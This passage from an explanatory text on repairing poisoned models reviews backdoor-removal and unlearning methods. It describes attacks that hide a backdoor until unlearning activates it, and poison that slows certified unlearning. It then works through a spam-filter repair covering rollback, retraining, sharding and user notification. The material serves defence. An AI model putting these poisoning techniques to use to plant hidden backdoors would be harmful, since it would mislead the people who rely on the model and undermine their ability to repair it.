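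Repairing a model is harder when the list of poisoned data is incomplete. According to *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026), existing methods get worse quickly when the defender has found less than 80% of the poison. Schoepf and Foster designed their method for this situation. It removed backdoors more successfully than the method they built on and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

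Some newer methods don't need the original poisoned examples. In *Subtract the Corruption*, Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025) assume that the company no longer has its training data but can collect a few examples of the same kind of corruption. They train the model briefly on these examples, which makes the fault worse, and measure how the weights change. They then restore the weights from before this training and move them in the opposite direction. This nearly eliminated backdoors with little loss of accuracy. With wrong labels, it recovered much of the lost accuracy but not all of it. The method requires the company to know what the corruption looks like, for example because an investigator has found the backdoor's trigger.

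*BackFlush* (2026) reports that planting a new backdoor in a language model and then removing it also removes backdoors that were already there. In its tests, the original attacks worked only about 1% of the time afterwards, and accuracy on clean inputs was about 99%. The method also preserves watermarks, which some owners hide in their models to identify them. These results are better than those of Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024), but they concern only backdoors. The earlier study covered several kinds of poison and mainly found that no method could handle all of them.

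Attackers can also prepare for unlearning. *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (2025) describes an attack in which the planted data partly suppresses its own backdoor until the company unlearns some of that data. In some of its tests, the backdoor's success rate more than doubled after unlearning. *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned data that slows down unlearning methods that have mathematical guarantees, which takes away their main advantage over retraining.

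Unlearning is therefore a reasonable stopgap when the company has no clean model to restore and retraining would take weeks. The company should still plan to retrain and, until then, keep the repaired model away from tasks where a surviving backdoor could do serious harm.

### Repairing the spam filter

The spam filter's company has a clean model and a small training set, so its choice is easier. If training takes about a minute per 200,000 messages, a run on the remaining 1.97 million takes about ten minutes:

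| | Rollback to model 11 | Retraining as model 16 |
|---|---|---|
| False reports in the training data | None | None, if the forty accounts acted alone |
| Honest "not spam" reports from weeks 12 to 15 | None | 170,000 |
| Computing time | None | About 10 minutes |
| Ready for use | At once | After staff have reviewed the accounts and tested the model |

The company should do both. Model 11 protects users while staff limit what new accounts can contribute and confirm which reports to remove. Model 16 then takes over. Models 12 to 15 don't need repair, because model 16 replaces them, but the company should keep them as evidence and mark them in the registry as unfit for use so that an engineer doesn't later restore one by mistake. The engineer can repair the business filter by repeating its fine-tuning from model 16, since unlearning would save only ten minutes and add risk.

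The choice would be harder if the filter were a large model that took 100 hours to train. The company could have prepared for this with sharded training, which Bourtoule and colleagues described in *Machine Unlearning*. Pawelczyk and colleagues cite it as an example of exact unlearning. The company would divide the 2 million messages into, say, 20 shards of 100,000, train a separate model on each, and let the 20 models vote on every new message. To remove an example completely, the company would retrain only the model whose shard contained it.

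The saving depends on how the company assigns the data. If it shuffles individual reports, the 30,000 false ones will end up in all 20 shards. If it keeps each account's reports together but assigns accounts at random, the forty accounts will still touch most of the shards:

```
expected shards touched = 20 × (1 - (19/20)^40) = 17.4
```

Retraining 17 shards takes about 85 of the original 100 hours. If the company instead groups accounts by the week they registered, and all forty registered in the same week, their data falls in one shard and retraining takes about 5 hours.

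Grouping also limits the attack before anyone notices it. With random assignment, roughly 17 of the 20 models each learn from about 1,700 false reports, which may be enough to change the outcome of the vote. When all the false reports are in one shard, they can skew only one of the 20 votes.

An attacker who knows the rule can register the accounts in forty different weeks, which removes most of the advantage. Sharding can also make the filter less accurate, because each model learns from a twentieth of the data. A rare scam with 100 examples in the full set would have about five in each shard. If all 20 models start from the same pretrained model, a backdoor in that model will affect every vote. Sharding makes most sense for a company that often retrains an expensive model and expects to remove data regularly, for example because users ask it to delete theirs.

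### Retesting and telling users

Before model 16 goes into service, staff run the usual tests and also test it on the pill advertisements that users reported. They should keep some of the reported messages out of the repair work for this test, because a model can learn to block the exact messages it has seen and still deliver similar ones. After unlearning, staff should repeat the tests for every known trigger, including those that had little effect before, since unlearning can make a weak backdoor stronger. The business filter needs its own tests because its fine-tuning could have changed how it handles the same messages.

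The deployment records show when models 12 to 15 were in service and which users they served. The company can run model 16 on the mail that those models delivered and warn the people who received messages that model 16 blocks. Some of these people may already have paid for the fake pill. A general notice to all users that the filter had a fault wouldn't help them much. The business customer needs a separate notice, particularly if it has built anything on its filter. If login records suggest that somebody stole one of the forty accounts, its owner is also a victim and needs help to secure it.

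The notice should distinguish what the records establish from what the company suspects. Jocher's advisory named a bypass of PyPI's signing as the apparent cause before the investigation had finished, and a public correction followed. Times can also be wrong, and a user who relied on LiteLLM's figure of 40 minutes could have missed an infection. Version numbers and hashes are safer because users can check them against their own build records, regardless of when they installed the software.
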